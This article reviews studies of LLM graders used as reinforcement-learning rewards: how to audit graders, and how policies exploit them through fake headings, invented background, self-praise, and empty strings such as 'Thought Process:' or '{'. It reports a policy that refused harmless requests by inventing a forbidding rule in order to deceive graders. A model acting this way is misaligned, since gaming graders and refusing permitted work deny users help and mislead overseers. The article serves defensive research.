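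The developer also has to decide when to remeasure the error rates, and can base a routine on audit guidance from Google, reported in October 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). Google recommends checking whether a grader gives the same output the same score each time, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using several graders.

The runs are practical to repeat often. According to Google, large swings in the score suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. Small swings don't show that the grader is right, because Deng and colleagues reported grading mistakes that were unanimous.

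Google recommends comparing graders with humans using measures that correct for chance agreement, as kappa does. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 graders, also finds that exact-match agreement overstates how well graders tell good answers from bad. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for monitoring a grader over time, though, because kappa also changes with the share of flawed recipes.

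Google's advice for using several graders includes giving each one a single criterion and running at least two different models on the same output. A change in how often the models agree can show that grading has deteriorated before anyone reviews the outputs. However, two models can make the same mistake, so human checks are still needed even when agreement is steady. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, compared majority votes with a correction that modelled each grader's error rates from five human-labelled datasets. The correction's largest error was 1.2%, half that of the best combination of 14 models.

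A routine for the recipe grader could look like this:

1. Every week, grade the same 50 recipes twice and compare the verdicts with each other and with the previous week's. If the grader runs on a supplier's servers, this may also reveal an unannounced update.
2. After any change to the grading model, the prompt or the rubric, rerun the grader on all the recipes that the cooks have rated and recalculate its error rates. Fiedler notes that this takes no new human labels, as long as the old ones still suit the models under test.
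3. Before grading a new model or a new kind of request, have the cooks rate a fresh random sample, including recipes that the grader passed.
4. If two different graders start to disagree more often, send some of the disputed recipes to the cooks, along with a random sample of those on which the graders agree.

The third step can catch a serious problem with a small sample. In the invented example, 60% of the new model's recipes are flawed, so a random sample of 50 would contain about 30 flawed ones. If the grader rejected nine of those, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from about 17% to 48%, which excludes the old figure of 50%. Based on the cooks' ratings alone, the share of sound recipes would be estimated at 40%, give or take 14 points, which rules out the 67% that the old error rates would give.

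Scores still need correcting when the grader stays fixed. Google's *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, a product announcement, recommends using the same metrics in testing and on live traffic, so that a change in scores reflects a change in the AI agent rather than in the measurement. But an unchanged grader can still make different errors on new outputs. A falling pass rate could mean worse recipes, or equally good recipes in a style that the grader marks down. When the grader also supplies a training reward, the outputs change throughout training, so a single check of the grader's errors at the start soon goes out of date.

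## What happens when a model is trained against a grader

When a grader supplies the training reward, the policy learns from the grader's mistakes as well as from its correct scores.

### The training loop

Three of the four experiments below use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, often eight.
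2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that prompt.
4. It adjusts the policy so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and answers with below-average scores become less likely.
5. The adjusted policy writes answers to new prompts, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

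$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that prompt. The table shows invented scores for four versions of the noodle recipe.

| Recipe | What a careful cook would find | Grader's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound and clear | 7 | +0.28 |
| B | Sound but vague about timing | 6 | −0.28 |
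| C | Underdone chicken, with a confident note that the recipe is foolproof | 9 | +1.39 |
| D | No sauce | 4 | −1.39 |

The grader ranked recipes A, B and D correctly, but its one mistake outweighs that. Training reinforces recipe C five times as strongly as recipe A, and it makes recipe B less likely even though a cook could serve it.

The algorithm also doesn't identify which part of a recipe earned the score. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, complains in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that every word of a successful answer gets credit, including the wrong turns. If recipe A called for two tablespoons of salt, training would make that line more likely too. Over many prompts such accidents should mostly cancel out if the salt error is equally common in high-scoring and low-scoring recipes, but an error that itself raises the score doesn't cancel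 out.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this by splitting the grader's score $J$ into three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The first term is the answer's real quality. $B$ is what the grader adds for features such as length or self-praise, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Training averages out the noise, but it can raise the score by increasing $B$ just as well as by improving quality. In this account, reward hacking occurs when the average $B$ keeps rising.

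### Why a grader can pass its tests and fail in training

Small biases matter more as a policy's answers to a prompt become alike, and a bias too small to affect a benchmark ranking can determine the whole update. Suppose three noodle recipes score 8.0, and a fourth that is no better scores 8.2 because it opens with a confident claim. The formula divides by the spread of the scores, so the fourth recipe's advantage is +1.73, more than recipe C got for a two-point lead.

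Training can also make a rare kind of answer common. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the original model (a KL penalty). If the weight of that penalty is $\beta$, the policy that maximises the total is:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the grader's score. In an invented example, one recipe in 100 has a flaw that leads the grader to score it 1.0, while every other recipe scores 0.7. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the share of flawed recipes rises from 1% to 17%. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, it rises to 80%, and with no penalty the highest-scoring policy writes only flawed recipes. A short training run may stop well before reaching these shares. A developer who tested this grader on the original model's recipes would have seen it make the mistake on only 1%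 of them.

The policy may also start to write answers unlike any in the test sample. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that high scores usually go with real quality early in training. Strong training pressure then pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were scarce in the grader's training data, and the scores for these outputs depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite evidence that reward errors are most serious among the highest-scoring answers, which training reinforces most.

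### Jokes that GPT-4.1 scored highly

In an informal experiment, a group of developers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write jokes, with GPT-4.1's score as the reward. They first asked GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen soon started repeating well-known jokes. A grader that scores one joke at a time can't penalize repetition across jokes.

The developers then wrote a longer rubric that also rewarded originality. The scores rose, and Qwen learned to write absurd stories, often ending with a "bonus joke". GPT-4.1 gave one story, which featured a tiny alien spaceship, 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, but the developers disagreed with those scores.

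In their last prompt, the developers asked only for humour but told GPT-4.1 to consider originality. The scores rose again, up to 9 out of 10, and the winners included a joke about a timeshare in hell. The developers suspected that GPT-4.1 overrated jokes about the devil scamming people, so they restarted training from an earlier point. The new winner was also absurd, although they hadn't asked for absurdity in the prompt.

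The developers' own sense of humour was the only held-out check. Nobody rated jokes from before and after training without knowing which were which, so we can't tell whether the jokes got worse or just failed to improve as much as their scores. The experiment does show how quickly a policy can learn the features that one grader rewards.

A better prompt for the grader may have helped, but not reliably. One reader asked Claude 3.7 to rate one of the jokes. It gave the joke 6 out of 10 but couldn't explain what was funny. When the reader added that many jokes would follow, some good and some bad, Claude gave it a 3 and described its faults accurately. Another reader who tried this also got accurate criticism, but a score of 7.

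Other joke-writing projects had similar problems. In one, o4-mini wrote jokes on set topics, and the reward multiplied a humour score by a relevance score. The grader counted a joke as relevant if it would be hard to adapt to another topic, and o4-mini produced long lists of topical references, which meet that definition without being funny. The reward rose only slightly, so training may not have caused this. *jokegen2-1t-rl*, a version of Kimi K2 Thinking trained on Qwen3-8B's scores, needed a rule against signalling laughter because, according to its developer, the model would otherwise learn to add such signals to every joke.

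### Headings and invented context

A policy can also exploit a grader that, unlike a grader of jokes, has a correct answer to compare against. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident during a comparison of rewards for another project. The project trained each of four small models with four reward mixes, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the response correct and 0 otherwise.

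Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of responses that GPT-4o judged correct jumped from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a benchmark that wasn't part of the training. This didn't happen in any of the other 15 runs.

SimpleQA was a held-out set of questions, but GPT-4o graded it too, so it wasn't an independent check. Su searched the responses for the reference answer or its main words. At the end of training, on 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer, and 85% of the responses judged correct didn't contain it. (The summary at the top of Su's post applies the 6.7% only to the responses judged correct, which doesn't match the table.) Before training, 8.0% of responses contained the reference answer, so the model had not learned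 to answer more questions.

Su doesn't explain why the training curve reached about 95% when the final test gave 31.3%. The case for reward hacking doesn't depend on the 95% figure, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The policy had learned a distinctive layout. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% contained a section of invented background, compared with at most 13%. GPT-4o's verdicts were also consistent. When Su graded the same responses five times, 95% to 97% of them got the same verdict every time.

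To test whether the layout caused the higher scores, Su had GPT-4o add headings and lists to existing responses without changing the answers, then graded them again. Su also repeated the reformatting with a stronger model. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o judged correct.

| Policy and benchmark | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
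| Before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| After training, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| After training, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's scores every time but lowered the trained model's scores in three of four tests. Su concludes that training had already brought the model's layout close to the best one for GPT-4o. That doesn't explain the fourth test, SimpleQA, where reformatting raised the trained model's score by ten points, nearly as much as it raised the untrained model's.

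The test is good evidence that layout influenced GPT-4o, as it does in ordinary grading, but it doesn't establish that layout explains the whole rise. Su doesn't report checking the reformatted responses for the reference answer, so the reformatting models may have corrected some of them. The invented background, which is content rather than layout, may also have contributed, and no test removed it while keeping the headings. The search for reference answers is also rough, because it misses correct answers that are worded differently.

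Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and hasn't seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the shorter prompt helped, because 15 of the 16 runs with the long prompt had no such jump either.

### Graders that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether graders that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and had it score answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these graders gave only a score, while others were also trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

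Each grader then supplied the reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, which ran for up to 1,200 steps, the training grader and gpt-oss-120b both scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

Most policies trained against graders that gave only a score eventually got the top mark of 9 from their training grader. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger graders delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty, tried at four strengths with the largest grader, didn't prevent it either.

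Policies trained against reasoning graders based on the 4B and 8B models scored highly with both the training grader and gpt-oss-120b. The table compares these outcomes with each grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

| Training grader | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
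|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, score only | 0.878 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, score only, with a rubric for each request | 0.897 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 0.860 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

The grader with the highest agreement on ordinary answers led to reward hacking, while the one with the lowest agreement led to high scores. A developer who chose a grader by agreement would therefore have picked one that failed. Graders that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before scoring produced better-scoring policies than those that wrote about 200, and those that wrote about 40 led to severe reward hacking.

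These results look better for reasoning graders than the answers justify. Liu and colleagues examined more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning grader and found the same deceptive strategy throughout. The policy declined harmless requests, invented a rule that seemed to forbid them, and added text praising its own response. gpt-oss-120b gave a high score to such a refusal even when the user had asked for an essay and got nothing useful. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policy found an effective strategy at about that point.

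The grading prompt already warned against answers designed to manipulate the score, because the team had seen such answers in early trials. Adding rules against this particular strategy didn't stop it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies also praised themselves, writing long evaluations of their own answers to mislead graders that used rubrics.

The same policy scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. That put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but it scored only 39.1% on difficult practical requests. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a reasoning grader that compared pairs of answers. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult requests, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Its answers included invented requirements, which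 they met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the user's request.

An 8-billion-parameter model had therefore learned to deceive much stronger graders, including GPT-4.1, which supplied none of the training scores. The Qwen policies did much worse on the benchmark, so training with a reasoning grader doesn't always produce this result.

gpt-oss-120b isn't an independent measure of quality, because the reasoning graders learned to imitate it. They probably inherited some of its weaknesses, and a policy that exploited those would score well with both. No human raters scored the policies, so the study can't show how much the answers improved before the policies came to rely on deception.

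### More convincing without being more correct

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author preprint, used questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The problems have numerical answers, so a model's answers can be checked in a way that persuasive wording can't affect. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and then judged them without seeing the correct one. It was then trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to make the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely.

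The hidden check compared the final number with the answer key. Neither the policy nor the grader had access to the result. Across three runs, the share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

The grader might have become more lenient during training, since it was the same model as the policy. Zhou tested this by keeping a copy of the original model as a fixed grader. On a smaller sample, that copy accepted 65% of wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the change.

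In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same. The gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This suggests that the cause was the grader's verdicts, not the training method.

Other graders made many of the same mistakes. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each grader accepted in the run with the smallest change.

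| Grader | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training grader | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Zhou used the unanimous verdict of graders from three model families as the reward, and the policy learned to produce answers that all three accepted. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which took no part in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

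The gap between the pass rate $p$ and the true share of correct answers $\theta$ follows from the same relation that corrects a grader's pass rate:

$$p-\theta = (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity}) - \theta(1-\text{sensitivity})$$

The gap can't exceed $1-\theta$, the share of answers that are wrong. A policy that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and the gap in Zhou's experiment came close to that. When the policy could reason before answering, it started at about 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The grader still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but few answers were wrong.

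The main reason not to apply the 74-point gap to ordinary training is that Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning. The same model could solve 93% of these problems when it reasoned, so the grader could have checked the answers but didn't.

Making the grader use that ability nearly removed the problem. The grader still accepted 72% of wrong answers when instructed to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing. Zhou then trained a policy with a reward that required the grader to solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's maths accuracy stayed flat.

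Using a grader to select answers can produce a similar gap without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each programming problem and judge them itself. With a single program per problem, the acceptance rate was 20 points above the share that passed hidden tests. With the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Writing its own solution before judging made this grader slightly worse, because its solutions were mostly wrong, but doing the same shrank an 8B grader's gap from 38 points to 23.

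The effect doesn't appear every time. Zhou repeated the maths experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and grader. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no clear change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise. A developer who tried this setup once could have concluded that it was safe.

### Whether reasoning graders solve the problem

Reasoning graders resist some exploits better. In Liu and colleagues' study, policies trained with graders that gave only a score ended up producing answers that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. Policies trained with reasoning graders had to find a strategy that also worked on gpt-oss-120b, which took much longer. That delay could help a developer who stops training early, though the study doesn't show whether the answers were good before the strategy appeared.

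But the strategy that finally emerged was harder to detect. A common way to look for reward hacking is to have a second, stronger grader score the policy during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a grader from another model family. A constant difference between the two graders' scores may only mean that one is stricter, while a widening gap suggests that the policy is adapting to the training grader. With Liu and colleagues' reasoning graders, the scores from the training grader and the stronger one rose together and the policy was deceiving both, so comparing the scores would not have revealed the reward hacking.

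Zhou's results suggest that how a grader reasons matters more than how much it writes. A grader that reasons about the policy's answer can end up justifying it. If the grader has to produce its own answer first, the policy's answer has less influence. This worked very well on school maths, where the grader could solve the problems and the numerical answers could be compared exactly.

Having the grader write its own answer first is unlikely to work as well on open-ended requests. Arena-Hard's instructions for difficult requests already tell the grader to do this before it compares the two candidates, and GPT-4.1 still favoured the deceptive policy. A sound noodle recipe could also differ from the grader's own without being wrong. The method would suit narrower questions. Before reading the recipe, the grader could write down a safe temperature for chicken and a reasonable amount of salt per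 serving, then compare those numbers with the recipe's.

### Karpathy's claim about long training

In Patel's interview, Karpathy argues that training against any language model grader is "almost guaranteed" to find answers that exploit it. A grader has billions of parameters, and no one can test it on every possible input. He thinks such training may work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

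Karpathy gives the example of a model trained on maths problems with a language model as the grader. The reward suddenly jumped, as if the model had solved every problem. Its solutions began sensibly but then turned into repeated meaningless letters, and the grader gave them full marks. Karpathy calls these adversarial examples, meaning inputs on which a model fails even though the right answer is obvious to a person. The grader's training data contained no such text, so the grader had not been trained to give it a low score.

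Adding the nonsense to the grader's training data with a score of zero would fix that case, but Karpathy objects that the new grader would have adversarial examples of its own. He accepts that they would probably become harder to find after several rounds of this, but he isn't sure, and he says the large AI companies may have made unpublished progress.

The experiments support his general point better than they support his numbers. Every policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a score-only grader was exploiting it by the end. But the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini kept improving on HealthBench well past step 100. Fifteen of Su's 16 runs had no sudden jump. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which used the grader's score as the only reward, reports just 14 exploits taking hold among 462 patterns tracked for 300 steps.

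These runs don't rule out exploits that would have appeared later or that the researchers weren't looking for. A limit on training steps is also hard to transfer between projects, because one step can cover a few hundred answers or several thousand. In Liu and colleagues' study, a developer who checked the policies trained with reasoning graders at step 600 would have seen slow, steady improvement, because the rapid rise in scores that came with the deceptive strategy had not yet begun.

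## Finding exploitable flaws before training and limiting them

The simplest audit is to give the grader answers with no content and count how many it accepts. If a grader accepts a single colon as a correct answer, a policy can earn the reward without attempting the task.

### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, arrived at this test after a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on questions with reference answers, and Qwen2.5-72B graded each response as correct or incorrect. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses contained only "Thought Process:", and the grader marked about 90% of all its responses correct.

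The team then tested other graders with ten strings of this kind. The strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, three English phrases that often open an answer, such as "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each grader saw a question, the correct reference answer and one of the strings. The general-purpose models had instructions to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete. The table shows how often the graders accepted the strings across five sets of maths and general questions.

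| Grader | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance of one string on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The results depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as correct on 58% of the school competition problems in MATH, but on none of the questions in one of the general sets. Comparing the models' verdicts with human ones wouldn't have revealed the weakness either, because ordinary responses rarely consist of only a colon. On 500 ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human raters.

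Some newer graders are much harder to fool, but not all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested graders on 471 maths problems with 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected almost everything, but accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 85% of the problems. Testing it with only a few other strings would have missed this flaw.

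*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same specially written but meaningless response to every request and reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. People can also attack graders by, for example, adding text optimised to change the verdict, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes.

### Why a better prompt may not fix it

Zhao and colleagues tried having the grader reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five runs. On one general dataset, this cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance from 51% to 5%. On GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, it raised that model's acceptance from 88% to 96% and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 88%. The test introduced the reasoning and the voting together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the increases.

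Removing the question from the prompt worked better. When Qwen2.5-72B was given only the response and the reference answer, its acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the response.

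Zhou found that a grader becomes much stricter when it solves the problem first, which seems to contradict this. But Zhou's grader compared its solution with the policy's answer, which is the right comparison. A grader that compares its solution with the reference checks only its own solution.

Even when the grader isn't shown the question, the wording of its prompt matters. With Zhao and colleagues' prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on at most 12% of the problems in any set. With a different prompt that also left out the question, Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that the same model accepted the phrase on 86% of their problems. The problems differed too, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap, but a developer should test the exact prompt that will supply the reward. On tasks with a definite final answer, a few lines of code can also reject responses that lack one before they reach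 the grader.

### Training the grader to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired the grader with more training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments incorrect. A typical fragment is just a statement that the writer needs to find the mode, the median and the average. They added the fragments to 160,000 existing examples of graded responses and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

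The repaired grader accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average and at most 2.9% of the time on any one set, although none of the strings was in the added data. Its kappa with human raters was 0.90, so it hadn't become strict at the expense of accuracy. The same model trained on only the original 160,000 examples accepted the strings 1.1% of the time on average, with a maximum of 11.5%. The original examples therefore accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained model's 12.6%, and adding the truncated answers mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

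Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against the repaired grader, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment that trained policies against repaired graders. The researchers searched for strings that a grader wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A fresh search still found strings that the repaired graders accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

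This is fairly strong evidence that repairing the grader helps, though it comes from one pairing of policy and grader. It also fits Karpathy's expectation that a repaired grader will have new weaknesses that are harder to find.

### Which flaw the policy will find first

To predict which flaw a policy will exploit first, Lyu, Zhao and Qin use exposure, expressed as the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per training step:

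$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain the pattern, and FPR is the grader's false acceptance rate for that pattern.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. It produces one pattern 2% of the time, and the grader accepts that pattern 61% of the time, which gives about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step. It produces a second pattern 0.5% of the time, and the grader accepts that one 90% of the time, which gives about 1.2. The first pattern earns rewards more than twice as fast, though an audit of the grader alone would rank the second as more dangerous.

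To test this, Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO, using the grader's verdict as the only reward. They looked for 14 patterns in the model's responses, including lone symbols, repeated verdicts, claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages. The model almost never produced these patterns unprompted, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matching any of them.

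The team therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning three copies of the model on its own correct answers, with some of those answers replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one copy, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. Setting these shares kept a pattern's frequency from depending on how readily graders accepted it. Before each run, the team measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the grader accepted it, and recorded the exposures.

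There were 36 main runs of 300 steps, with seven graders:

- 24 runs combined four graders with hard and easy problems and the three copies of the policy.
- Nine runs tested three more graders on hard problems.
- Three runs used policies with no planted patterns.

The team counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong outputs that contained it and fooled the grader, out of all outputs, had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. In all 12 runs where this happened, the pattern exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest frequency in only 2, and in 5 it had neither.

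Accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit a grader. One grader, fine-tuned to check maths, scored 97.9% on the policy's ordinary answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from scored 93.3%, and the policy exploited it in one of three runs. The fine-tuned grader accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it on 13%.

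Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false acceptance rate in predicting whether a pattern will be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the first four graders, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97% of the time, and a higher false acceptance rate 94% of the time. A developer who can't sample the policy can therefore still learn a good deal from each pattern's false acceptance rate.

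Ten further runs provide some of the best evidence. In six, the team planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and either frequency or false acceptance rate predicted the other. Exposure predicted correctly in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one of the patterns, as a developer's patch might, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. When the rule blocked the pattern previously exploited first, another took its place, and the first exploit came only 10 or 20 steps later. Fixing only the most exposed flaw may therefore delay exploitation very little.

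How widely a flaw applies may also matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this with a checker that accepts one wrong answer on each of 64 problems, varying how many problems share the same wrong answer. Although the false acceptance rate stays fixed, this sharing can either suppress or amplify reward hacking.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

All 12 exploited runs used the hard problems, of which the policy solved about 17% before training. It solved about 76% of the easy problems, and in those runs the policy did not learn to exploit any pattern, even at exposures of up to 9.4. On the hard problems, an exposure of 1.92 was enough to lead to exploitation in one run.

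Part of the explanation is the way GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. If the grader accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of:

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This follows from the usual advantage formula when rewards are 0 or 1, with the 7 coming from the sample standard deviation. If the grader accepts only one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.5, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer when it accepts six. On a hard problem, a lone "{" may be the only answer that gets a reward, so one update pushes the policy strongly towards it. In these experiments, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

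The policy's alternatives matter as well. A pattern gains ground on average only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Suppose the grader accepts a pattern 61% of the time. On hard problems, where it accepts about 21% of all answers, the pattern is an improvement. On easy problems, where it accepts about 65%, the pattern does slightly worse than an honest attempt, and training should make it rarer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin turned this into a second score:

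$$\hat p\,\frac{\text{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the grader accepts. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it was low for patterns that were common but brought little or no extra reward on easy problems.

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, supports this explanation. Training with a checker that always accepted answers containing the word "python" cut the policy's accuracy on arithmetic tasks to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

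The hard and easy problems in the exposure study also differed in their mix of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. A developer should still run the audit on the hardest requests planned for training, because an average over all requests can make it look as though exploiting a flaw doesn't increase reward.

### Where the prediction stops

The exposure study used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with whole-number reference answers. A larger model might find patterns that weren't on the list of 14, and a grader of recipes usually has no reference answer. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six two-pattern runs. The three runs without planted patterns had no exploitation, so the study doesn't show how often a policy would find these flaws on its own. The 12 runs with exploitation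 started from only three copies of the policy, so they aren't fully independent.

Exposure predicts which pattern the model exploits first, but not which it exploits later. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first exploit appears in most of a group's outputs, the average reward rises, and only a pattern that the grader accepts even more often can become more common. A flaw with a very high acceptance rate therefore remains dangerous even if it is too rare to be exploited first.

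### Checking the policy while it trains

The record of a training run contains prompts, answers and the grader's verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record can't reveal which accepted answers are exploits. If the recipe grader passes 80 recipes out of 100, its log looks the same whether all 80 are sound or 17 of them are flawed. A developer needs some information about the answers' quality from outside the grader.

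Comparing the training grader with a second, stronger one is the cheapest way to find its flaws. *Rubric Dropout* tracks both graders' overall scores and the share of criteria that the training grader passes and the stronger one rejects. But Liu and colleagues' deceptive policies fooled both graders, so people should read some of the answers too.

Rephrasing the policy's answers is another useful test. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers trained a policy against a model that scored individual reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the responses. The policy had earned that part of its reward by wording its answers in a particular way. A developer has to check that the rephrasing hasn't corrected or added mistakes, which was a weakness of Su's reformatting test. Rephrasing also can't detect an exploit in the content, such as an invented rule that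 excuses the policy from answering.

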